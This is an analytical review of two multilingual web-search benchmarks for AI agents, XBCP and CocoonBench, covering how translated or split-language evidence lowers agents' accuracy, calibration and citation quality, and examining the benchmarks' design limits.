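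With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, each of the four agents lost 16 to 23 points of accuracy. This was a quarter to a third of DeepSeek's original score and more than half of each of the others'. These figures slightly understate the effect of translation, because a twelfth of the evidence is still in English. In the one-language arrangement, DeepSeek correctly answered 71.4% of the questions whose evidence was in English and 39.6% of the rest.

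DeepSeek scored 6.5 points higher in the mixed arrangement, probably because it had more chances to find a first supporting document. If a question has six supporting documents in randomly chosen languages, the chance that at least one is in English is $1-(11/12)^6$, or 41%. The other agents did about equally badly in both arrangements.

DeepSeek lost 27 to 28 points of accuracy with BM25, more than with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Its evidence recall with BM25 was 16% to 25% in the four African languages, which use the Latin alphabet, but only 1% to 6% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This may be because BM25 can still match names that are spelled the same way in English and the document's language. Multilingual embedding models didn't always do better than BM25. With the older Multilingual-E5-large, GPT-OSS-20B answered only 3.4% of the questions in the one-language arrangement, about the same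 as with BM25.

### More searches, misplaced confidence and worse citations

Translation made the agents search more. DeepSeek's average rose from 28.5 searches per question to 33.1 in the mixed arrangement and 34.9 in the one-language arrangement, but the extra searches didn't make up for the loss. At high reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-20B answered 15.2% of the questions in the one-language arrangement, using 28.7 searches per question. It got the same score on the original corpus at low effort with only two searches per question.

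When Lu and colleagues added GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to each query, the model's accuracy in the one-language arrangement rose from 11.9% to 14.6%, with slightly fewer searches. The same change raised its accuracy on the original corpus by 3.3 points, so the gap between the two didn't narrow.

The agents also became less calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their accuracy less closely. If an agent is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 50 right, the gap is 30 points. Calibration error combines such gaps across levels of confidence. In the one-language arrangement, it rose from 11.9% to 19.4% for DeepSeek and from 42.5% to 57.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 22 points, so its confidence must have fallen too, but by less than its accuracy. Some of the error may come from the grading, because the judge records 100% confidence when a response doesn't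 state any.

Citations were also less accurate. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are on the evidence list, and citation recall is the share of the list that the answer cites. In the one-language arrangement, DeepSeek's precision fell from 85.8% to 70.8% and its recall from 61.3% to 48.3%. GPT-OSS-120B's precision fell from 50.9% to 26.3%. Unlike DeepResearch Bench's FACT, citation precision doesn't measure whether a page supports the claim, so citing a supporting page that isn't on the list counts as a mistake.

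Most of the bad citations followed failed searches. In the one-language arrangement, 248 of GPT-OSS-120B's answers cited documents but none from the evidence list. For 164 of these, the model's searches had never returned a listed document. For the other 84, the searches had returned one, but the model cited something else.

### Results by language

The table covers the one-language setting with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The last column gives Qwen3.6's accuracy with oracle retrieval, where Lu and colleagues gave the model all the supporting documents. They didn't run this test on DeepSeek. All figures are percentages except the experts' ratings of translation accuracy.

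| Evidence language | Translation accuracy (1–5) | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek evidence recall | Qwen3.6 accuracy | Qwen3.6 with all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 71.4 | 75.4 | 42.9 | 92.9 |
| German | 4.74 | 58.0 | 70.5 | 27.5 | 94.2 |
| Portuguese | 4.89 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 23.2 | 95.7 |
| Chinese | 4.82 | 51.4 | 56.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 |
| French | 4.82 | 50.7 | 58.6 | 26.1 | 97.1 |
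| Korean | 4.46 | 42.0 | 47.0 | 10.1 | 85.5 |
| Spanish | 4.87 | 42.0 | 63.8 | 21.7 | 89.9 |
| Swahili | 4.52 | 34.8 | 51.3 | 17.4 | 89.9 |
| Wolof | 4.18 | 31.9 | 42.7 | 14.5 | 87.0 |
| Yoruba | 4.12 | 24.6 | 44.2 | 7.2 | 94.2 |
| Zulu | 4.10 | 23.2 | 34.4 | 4.3 | 78.3 |
| Japanese | 4.44 | 20.3 | 40.1 | 4.3 | 73.9 |

DeepSeek correctly answered 28.6% of the questions with evidence in the four African languages and 45.9% of those with evidence in the seven better-resourced ones. Japanese is the exception to this pattern, with the lowest accuracy of any language.

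Each language has its own questions, however, and some sets may be harder than others. With 69 questions in a set, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Comparing each set's scores before and after translation would separate the effect of the language from the difficulty of the questions, but the published results by language cover only the translated corpus.

Lu and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages mainly make evidence harder to find. Qwen3.6's results support this. When given all the evidence, it scored 87.3% in the African languages and 89.7% in the other seven. The gap was wider for the other two agents tested this way, about 4 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 10 for GPT-OSS-20B, so a small model can also have trouble reading these languages.

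### When the agent has all the evidence

GPT-OSS-20B shows why finding and using evidence need separate tests. The table gives its accuracy, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B for the searches.

| | Original | One language | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for evidence | 32.89% | 11.93% | 20.96 points |
| All evidence supplied | 90.36% | 77.59% | 12.77 points |

The agent had every document and didn't need to search, so the 12.77-point loss comes from difficulty understanding the translated text and connecting it to the English question, or from errors introduced by the translation. The agent still answered 77.59% of the questions when given the documents, compared with 11.93% when it had to search for them, so finding the evidence is the much bigger obstacle.

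The 12.77-point loss from translation applies only when the agent has all the evidence for every question. In a search it usually doesn't, and it can't misread documents it hasn't found. Subtracting 12.77 from 20.96 therefore doesn't show that about 13 points of the total loss came from using evidence and 8 from finding it.

A rough model shows how misleading the subtraction is. Suppose the agent finds enough evidence for a share $f$ of the questions and correctly answers a share $u$ of those, so that its accuracy is $fu$. Taking $u$ from the oracle test gives

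$$f_{\text{original}} = \frac{0.3289}{0.9036} = 0.364, \qquad f_{\text{translated}} = \frac{0.1193}{0.7759} = 0.154$$

Changing one factor at a time gives these estimates:

| What gets worse | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only using evidence | 0.364 × 0.7759 = 28.2% | 4.7 points |
| Only finding evidence | 0.154 × 0.9036 = 13.9% | 19.0 points |
| Both | 11.9% | 21.0 points |

On this estimate, finding the evidence matters far more than using it, the opposite of what the subtraction suggests. The two separate losses add up to almost 24 points, more than the actual loss, because questions that either problem alone would lose are counted twice.

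The model assumes that an agent uses evidence as well during a search as it does in the oracle test, where there are no distractors. It also treats finding evidence and using it as independent, but each search depends on what the agent understood from the last one. For example, an agent that can't extract an author's name from a Zulu staff page can't search for that author's papers. The log would show a failed search even though the agent failed because it misread the page.

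The other agents lost less when they had all the evidence. GPT-OSS-120B lost 9.4 points and Qwen3.6 lost 4.7. Lu and colleagues also gave the two GPT-OSS models the instructions and question in the same language as the evidence. Accuracy fell by a further 5 to 6 points, even though the models no longer had to switch languages. Lu and colleagues infer that these models follow instructions better in English, though the translated questions may also have lost some of their clues.

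### Are translated pages a fair test?

Translation can remove the detail that a question depends on, and an average rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't rule that out. In the oracle test, where Qwen3.6 had all the evidence, it answered 89.2% of the questions correctly in the one-language arrangement. At most about 11% can therefore have lost a necessary fact, unless the model answered some from memory. The true share is probably lower, because Qwen3.6 also failed 6% of the questions with the original documents. The experts' ratings don't match the pattern of failures either. Yoruba had one of the lowest ratings for accuracy, but Qwen3.6 did better with the Yoruba documents than with the English ones.

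A translation can keep every fact and still make a page harder to find. GPT-5.4 was instructed to translate everything, including proper nouns and titles. A real Yoruba page about the bread-making paper would probably give its English title, which an English query could match. A translated page might give only a Yoruba version, which the agent would also have to turn back into English for its answer. If XBCP kept the 512-token limit on page previews, agents also saw less of pages translated into languages like Yoruba and Zulu, because text in those languages usually takes more tokens than the same text in English.

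Translating the documents back into English and rerunning the test would help measure how much information the first translation lost. If accuracy returned nearly to its original level, lost information could explain little of the drop. If accuracy stayed low, the result would be harder to interpret, because the second translation would add errors too.

Translated pages also cover different material from natural ones. XBCP contains Wolof versions of English web pages, many of which probably have no counterpart on the real Wolof web. It therefore provides little evidence of how well an agent finds local information that exists only in Wolof. *XRAG*, by Liu, Trenous and colleagues, instead builds questions from recent news articles to test models when the user's language differs from that of the retrieved documents.

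Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had native or highly proficient speakers write the 423 questions in *HyperBrowseComp* in 13 languages, without starting from English ones. They wanted to keep the local terms, cultural references and search habits that translation can lose. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest accuracy, 31.7%, but many of the questions also require videos, scanned documents or maps, so we can't tell from the score how much of the difficulty comes from language. XBCP gives up natural pages to measure the effect of language separately.

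An agent can search XBCP entirely in English, because the embedding retrievers match queries with documents across languages. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CocoonBench* that varying the language of the evidence doesn't guarantee that an agent has to search in more than one language.

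## CocoonBench: questions whose evidence is split between languages

CocoonBench, which Tencent's Hunyuan team published in November 2026, is meant to require searching in more than one language. Each of its 200 questions depends on hidden entities, meaning people, places or things that the question describes but doesn't name. No single language has a name for all of them. An agent is in a "cocoon" when it keeps searching in languages where the evidence doesn't appear.

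The questions come from a fixed copy of Wikidata, the free database of facts that supports Wikipedia. Wikidata stores each entity once, under an ID number, and volunteers can add its name in any number of languages. Many obscure entities have names in only one or two languages.

### A church in French and a monk in Serbian

One question, in simplified form, asks which country a town is in. The town has a church named after the Archangel Gabriel, and a hieromonk (a monk who is also a priest) was born in a village in the town's territory.

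In the copy of Wikidata, the church has a French name, *église Saint-Gabriel de Čelinac*, and the monk, Iguman Antonije, has a Serbian one. Neither has a name in the other's language. Antonije was born in Grabovac, a village that belongs to Čelinac, so both clues lead to the town of Čelinac and the answer is Bosnia and Herzegovina.

A language cover is a set of languages such that every hidden entity needed for the answer has a name in at least one of them. The smallest cover here is French and Serbian.

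### Three tests for a question

Zeng and colleagues keep a question only if it passes three tests. First, the clues together must fix one answer. Let $C_i$ be the set of all targets in Wikidata that fit clue $i$, and $x^*$ the intended target. With $N$ clues, the test requires

$$C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_N = \{x^*\}$$

The first clue fits every town with a church named after Gabriel, and the second fits every town whose territory includes a hieromonk's birthplace. Only Čelinac fits both. When the question asks for a property of the target, such as its country, a function $F$ returns that property.

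Second, every clue must be necessary. If the question loses clue $i$, the remaining clues must allow more than one answer:

$$\left|F\Big(\bigcap_{j \neq i} C_j\Big)\right| > 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

The test counts answers instead of targets, so without the monk there must be towns in at least two countries that fit.

Third, the smallest language cover must contain at least two languages. If $R$ is the set of hidden entities that the agent needs as search terms and $\Lambda(v)$ the set of languages with a name for entity $v$, the size of the smallest cover is

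$$\tau(R) = \min\{\,|L| : L \cap \Lambda(v) \neq \emptyset \text{ for every } v \in R\,\}$$

If the church also had a Serbian name, Serbian alone would cover both entities, so $\tau$ would be 1 and the question would fail. To count towards this test, an entity must also have neither an English nor a Chinese name in the copy.

Two languages are enough to answer 80.5% of the questions. These questions cover 94 language pairs, most often Lithuanian and Russian (8% of all questions) and Dutch and Ukrainian (6%).

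The first test guarantees a unique answer only within Wikidata. A town in Greece might have a church of Gabriel and be the birthplace of a hieromonk, even though nobody has entered those facts in the database. An agent that found that town would have a valid answer, at least under the simplified wording of the question, but the judge would mark it wrong.

### Three prompt versions and a search for shortcuts

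Every question exists in English, Chinese and a designated language, one that has a name for an entity in one of the clues. For the Čelinac question, the designated language is French. There are 33 designated languages, and the most common is Lithuanian, with 22 questions. Chinese is a control because it has plenty of text online but no special connection to the clues.

People checked every Chinese version against the Wikidata facts, but only 20 of the English and 20 of the designated-language translations. The team corrected the one English and two designated-language translations that failed. If the same failure rate holds for the 180 designated-language translations that nobody checked, about 18 are faulty.

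A question could pass all three tests and still be easy to answer with one good query. To screen out such questions, the team searched Google in Chinese, English and each language of the smallest cover. In each language they tried one query for the whole question and one for each clue. A question with two clues and a two-language cover therefore got 12 queries. The team dropped the question if the answer appeared in a result's title, snippet or web address.

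They then checked that moving between languages led to the answer. One question asks for the present name of the settlement that was the long-term headquarters of a Soviet labour camp where two men died, a former judicial official and a veterinarian who had been a mayor. Chinese and English queries brought up other camps. A Latvian query turned up the names of the veterinarian, Teodors Ermansons, and the camp, Vyatlag. A Russian query about Vyatlag then gave the settlement's name, Lesnoy. The ten models answered this question correctly in 9 of 30 runs.

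This screening covers only a fixed set of queries and doesn't open any pages. An agent can try hundreds of other wordings, and one of them may reach the answer in English.

### How ten models did

The agents used Google and could make up to 1,000 rounds of tool calls in six hours. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the final answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score over the three prompt versions, 69.7% (95% interval 64.0% to 75.2%), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, 33.8% (28.2% to 39.5%). Unlike MARCA's error bars, these intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of questions. The other eight models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

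The agents read web pages only as summaries written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the lowest-scoring of the ten, so any agent could miss a name that a summary left out.

No prompt language was best for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest gap between its best and worst prompt versions, at 11.5 points. In paired comparisons of the same model on the same question, prompts in the designated language scored 1.7 points below those in Chinese and 0.7 points above those in English. Both 95% intervals include zero, so starting in a language that names one of the entities brought no detectable gain.

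Several stronger models were already available when the results came out. Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that its successor, Opus 5, beat it on a test of agentic search, scoring 90.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the November model of that name scored 82.1% on WANDR, another search test, compared with 72.3% for Opus 5.5. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* that OpenAI released that model on November 17. None of these stronger models was among the ten, nor were any of Google's, so 69.7% may be well below what the best agents can do.

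### A checklist for the search itself

The team stores a record of how it built each question, and this record doubles as a checklist for the agent's log. For the Čelinac question, it has these items, in order:

1. The agent searched or opened a page in French, and did so in Serbian.
2. Something on the path between the clues and the answer appeared, such as Grabovac.
3. Both bridge entities appeared. A bridge entity is the one that leads into a clue's evidence, here the church and the monk.
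4. The answer's Wikidata ID or its exact Wikipedia address appeared.

A program marks these items by fixed rules, using a language detector for the queries and looking for IDs, web addresses and names. Unlike in checklist accuracy, only the first unmet item counts, and it determines the label. The table gives the share of each label among the wrong answers that the program could classify.

| Stage | What happened | Share of errors |
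|---|---|---|
| Languages | Stayed in the prompt language or fell back on English | 5.8% |
| Languages | Switched, but to languages outside the cover | 22.2% |
| Languages | Covered some of the required languages | 37.8% |
| Evidence path | Covered the languages but found nothing on the path | 9.6% |
| Evidence path | Missed at least one bridge entity | 19.3% |
| Evidence path | Found every bridge entity but not the answer's page | 3.5% |
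| Answer | Saw the answer's page, or a link to it, and still failed | 1.9% |

The first stage accounts for 65.7% of the errors, the second for 32.3% and the last for 1.9%.

In one run of the most common kind, Claude Opus 4.8 made 36 queries in Ukrainian and opened 31 Ukrainian pages, but never tried Dutch, the other language it needed. In another run, it could have identified a river from Hungarian and Slovak sources, but it searched in Russian and read about museums in the North Caucasus. Runs entirely in English were rare, though Claude made 439 queries, all in English, while looking for an art gallery.

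Almeida and colleagues suggested that some models search in English whatever the language of the question. On CocoonBench, agents rarely searched only in English, but they used it often. After a run had started using one of the required languages, 40.9% of later queries in wrong runs and 33.5% in correct runs were still in English.

The 1.9% for the last stage underestimates how often agents overlooked the answer. A mention of the answer by name doesn't count, and if the answer's page appears in a run that never meets an earlier item, the program labels the run with that item instead. In one run, GPT-5.5's search results contained strong evidence for the answer, a national park on the Dniester, but the program labelled the run as missing a bridge entity. Liang and colleagues, who looked for the answer anywhere in the retrieved text, found it in a quarter of the failed runs they studied.

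### Where each model stopped

The next table gives the shares by model. The published percentages also imply how many errors the program classified for each model, out of about 600 runs.

| Model | Classified errors | Languages | Evidence path | Answer seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 161 | 80.7% | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 164 | 60.4% | 39.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 192 | 58.3% | 40.1% | 1.6% |
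| GLM-5.3 | 239 | 68.6% | 31.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 247 | 38.5% | 54.7% | 6.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 255 | 76.5% | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 272 | 71.3% | 27.6% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 273 | 73.3% | 24.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 284 | 64.4% | 33.5% | 2.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 294 | 65.6% | 33.7% | 0.7% |

Language failures make up a larger share of errors for Claude than for any other model because it made so few errors of other kinds. Claude failed at the language stage 130 times, and Kimi K3 failed there 95 times. But after reaching the right languages, Kimi lost the evidence path 135 times, compared with 31 for Claude. Kimi would therefore gain most from handling evidence better at that later stage.

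The table omits errors with missing or incomplete logs, and the share omitted differs between models. Based on its accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave about 400 wrong answers, and the program classified 273 of them. For Claude, it classified 161 of about 180.

### What changes with the prompt language

| Share of classified errors | Chinese | English | Designated language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the prompt language or fell back on English | 7.9% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
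| Switched to languages outside the cover | 16.7% | 14.4% | 34.3% |
| Covered some of the languages | 51.3% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Lost the evidence path | 22.0% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Saw the answer | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a designated-language prompt helps agents get further but also keeps some of them on a wrong route. Much of this pattern could come from how coverage is defined. An agent counts as having covered some of the languages only if it enters a required language other than the prompt's. When the prompt is in one of two required languages, entering the other normally completes the coverage, so partial coverage is rarely possible.

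A question about a church in Krasyliv, Ukraine, shows the effect. The question's cover is Dutch and Polish, and Claude never searched in Dutch in any of the three versions. With the English and Chinese prompts, it made some Polish queries, so the program labelled both runs as partly covered. With the Polish prompt, searching in Polish earned no credit and Claude also followed leads in Ukrainian and Russian, so the program labelled that run "wrong language".

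Failures on the evidence path rise for a similar reason. When the prompt is in a required language, the agent will usually make some queries in that language anyway, which covers one of the languages it needs. More runs therefore pass the language stage and fail later, while accuracy stays about the same.

### Did missing languages cause the failures?

It is tempting to read the 65.7% as the share of errors that better language choices would prevent. The correct runs suggest otherwise. The team put them through the same checklist, and the published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

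| Where the checklist stopped | Wrong runs | Correct runs | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages not covered | 1,565 | 2,280 | 59% |
| Evidence path incomplete | 770 | 645 | 46% |
| Answer's page seen | 46 | 226 | 83% |

About 72% of the correct runs never covered the required languages, a higher share than among the wrong runs. Agents that covered them were right 52% of the time, compared with 59% for those that didn't.

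This doesn't mean that using more languages does harm, because an agent that finds the answer early stops, while one that hasn't found it keeps searching and has more chances to try every language. Harder questions probably also need longer searches. The median share of queries in the required languages was in fact higher for correct runs (25.0%) than for wrong runs (13.7%). But the languages in the cover evidently weren't necessary for most of the correct answers. Agents may have found another route, remembered the facts or guessed. A guess has a fair chance of being right on the Čelinac question, because few countries have many hieromonks.

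The language labels are also imprecise. The program takes a page's language from its Wikipedia address, so an agent that reads a Serbian newspaper apparently gets no credit for entering Serbian. A single query is enough to enter a language, but the language detector is right about 96.5% of the time on its own test data. At that rate, a run with 100 queries would have three or four wrong labels, any of which could add a language the agent never used.

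Later items on the checklist are more closely associated with success. Among runs that covered the languages, those that reached the evidence path were right 56.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the others. Among runs that reached the path, those that found every bridge entity were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the others. These comparisons don't prove cause either, since every item is easier to meet on easier questions. A direct experiment would be to tell the agent, in half of the runs, which languages to search, and then compare the accuracy of the two halves.

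### When Wikidata has no English name

An entity can have an English name that no volunteer has entered in Wikidata, so a missing name there may not be the obstacle to searching the web that CocoonBench assumes. For example, Tourism BiH has an English page, *The Orthodox Church of Holy Archangels Gabriel*, about a church in Čelinac that appears to be the one in the question. An agent that finds this page learns the town's name without using French.

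Missing names are common in Wikidata, especially for obscure entities. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that fewer than 15% of the least popular entities had a Japanese or Chinese name. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found German names for 68.2% of people, French names for 62.5% and Swahili names for 5.1% in August 2026. It also reports English names for 100%, which is hard to reconcile with Iguman Antonije's missing English name.

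These gaps make it easy to generate questions like CocoonBench's, but they don't show how often people need to ask them. Tencent's team chose clues because their names were missing from sources in some languages, and few everyday questions require combining a church named only in French sources with a monk named only in Serbian ones. The accuracy figures therefore apply to a rare kind of search, though it may matter more to people whose own language has little text online.

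Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add termbox language code mul to reduce redundancy* describes a recent change to Wikidata that lets an entity have one default name that applies to every language, so that editors don't have to enter the same spelling hundreds of times. An entity with a default name may have no separate English name, even though English readers see a name on its page. Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they treated default names. If they ignored them, some questions may have a smaller language cover than the record shows. Recomputing the covers with default names included would show how many.
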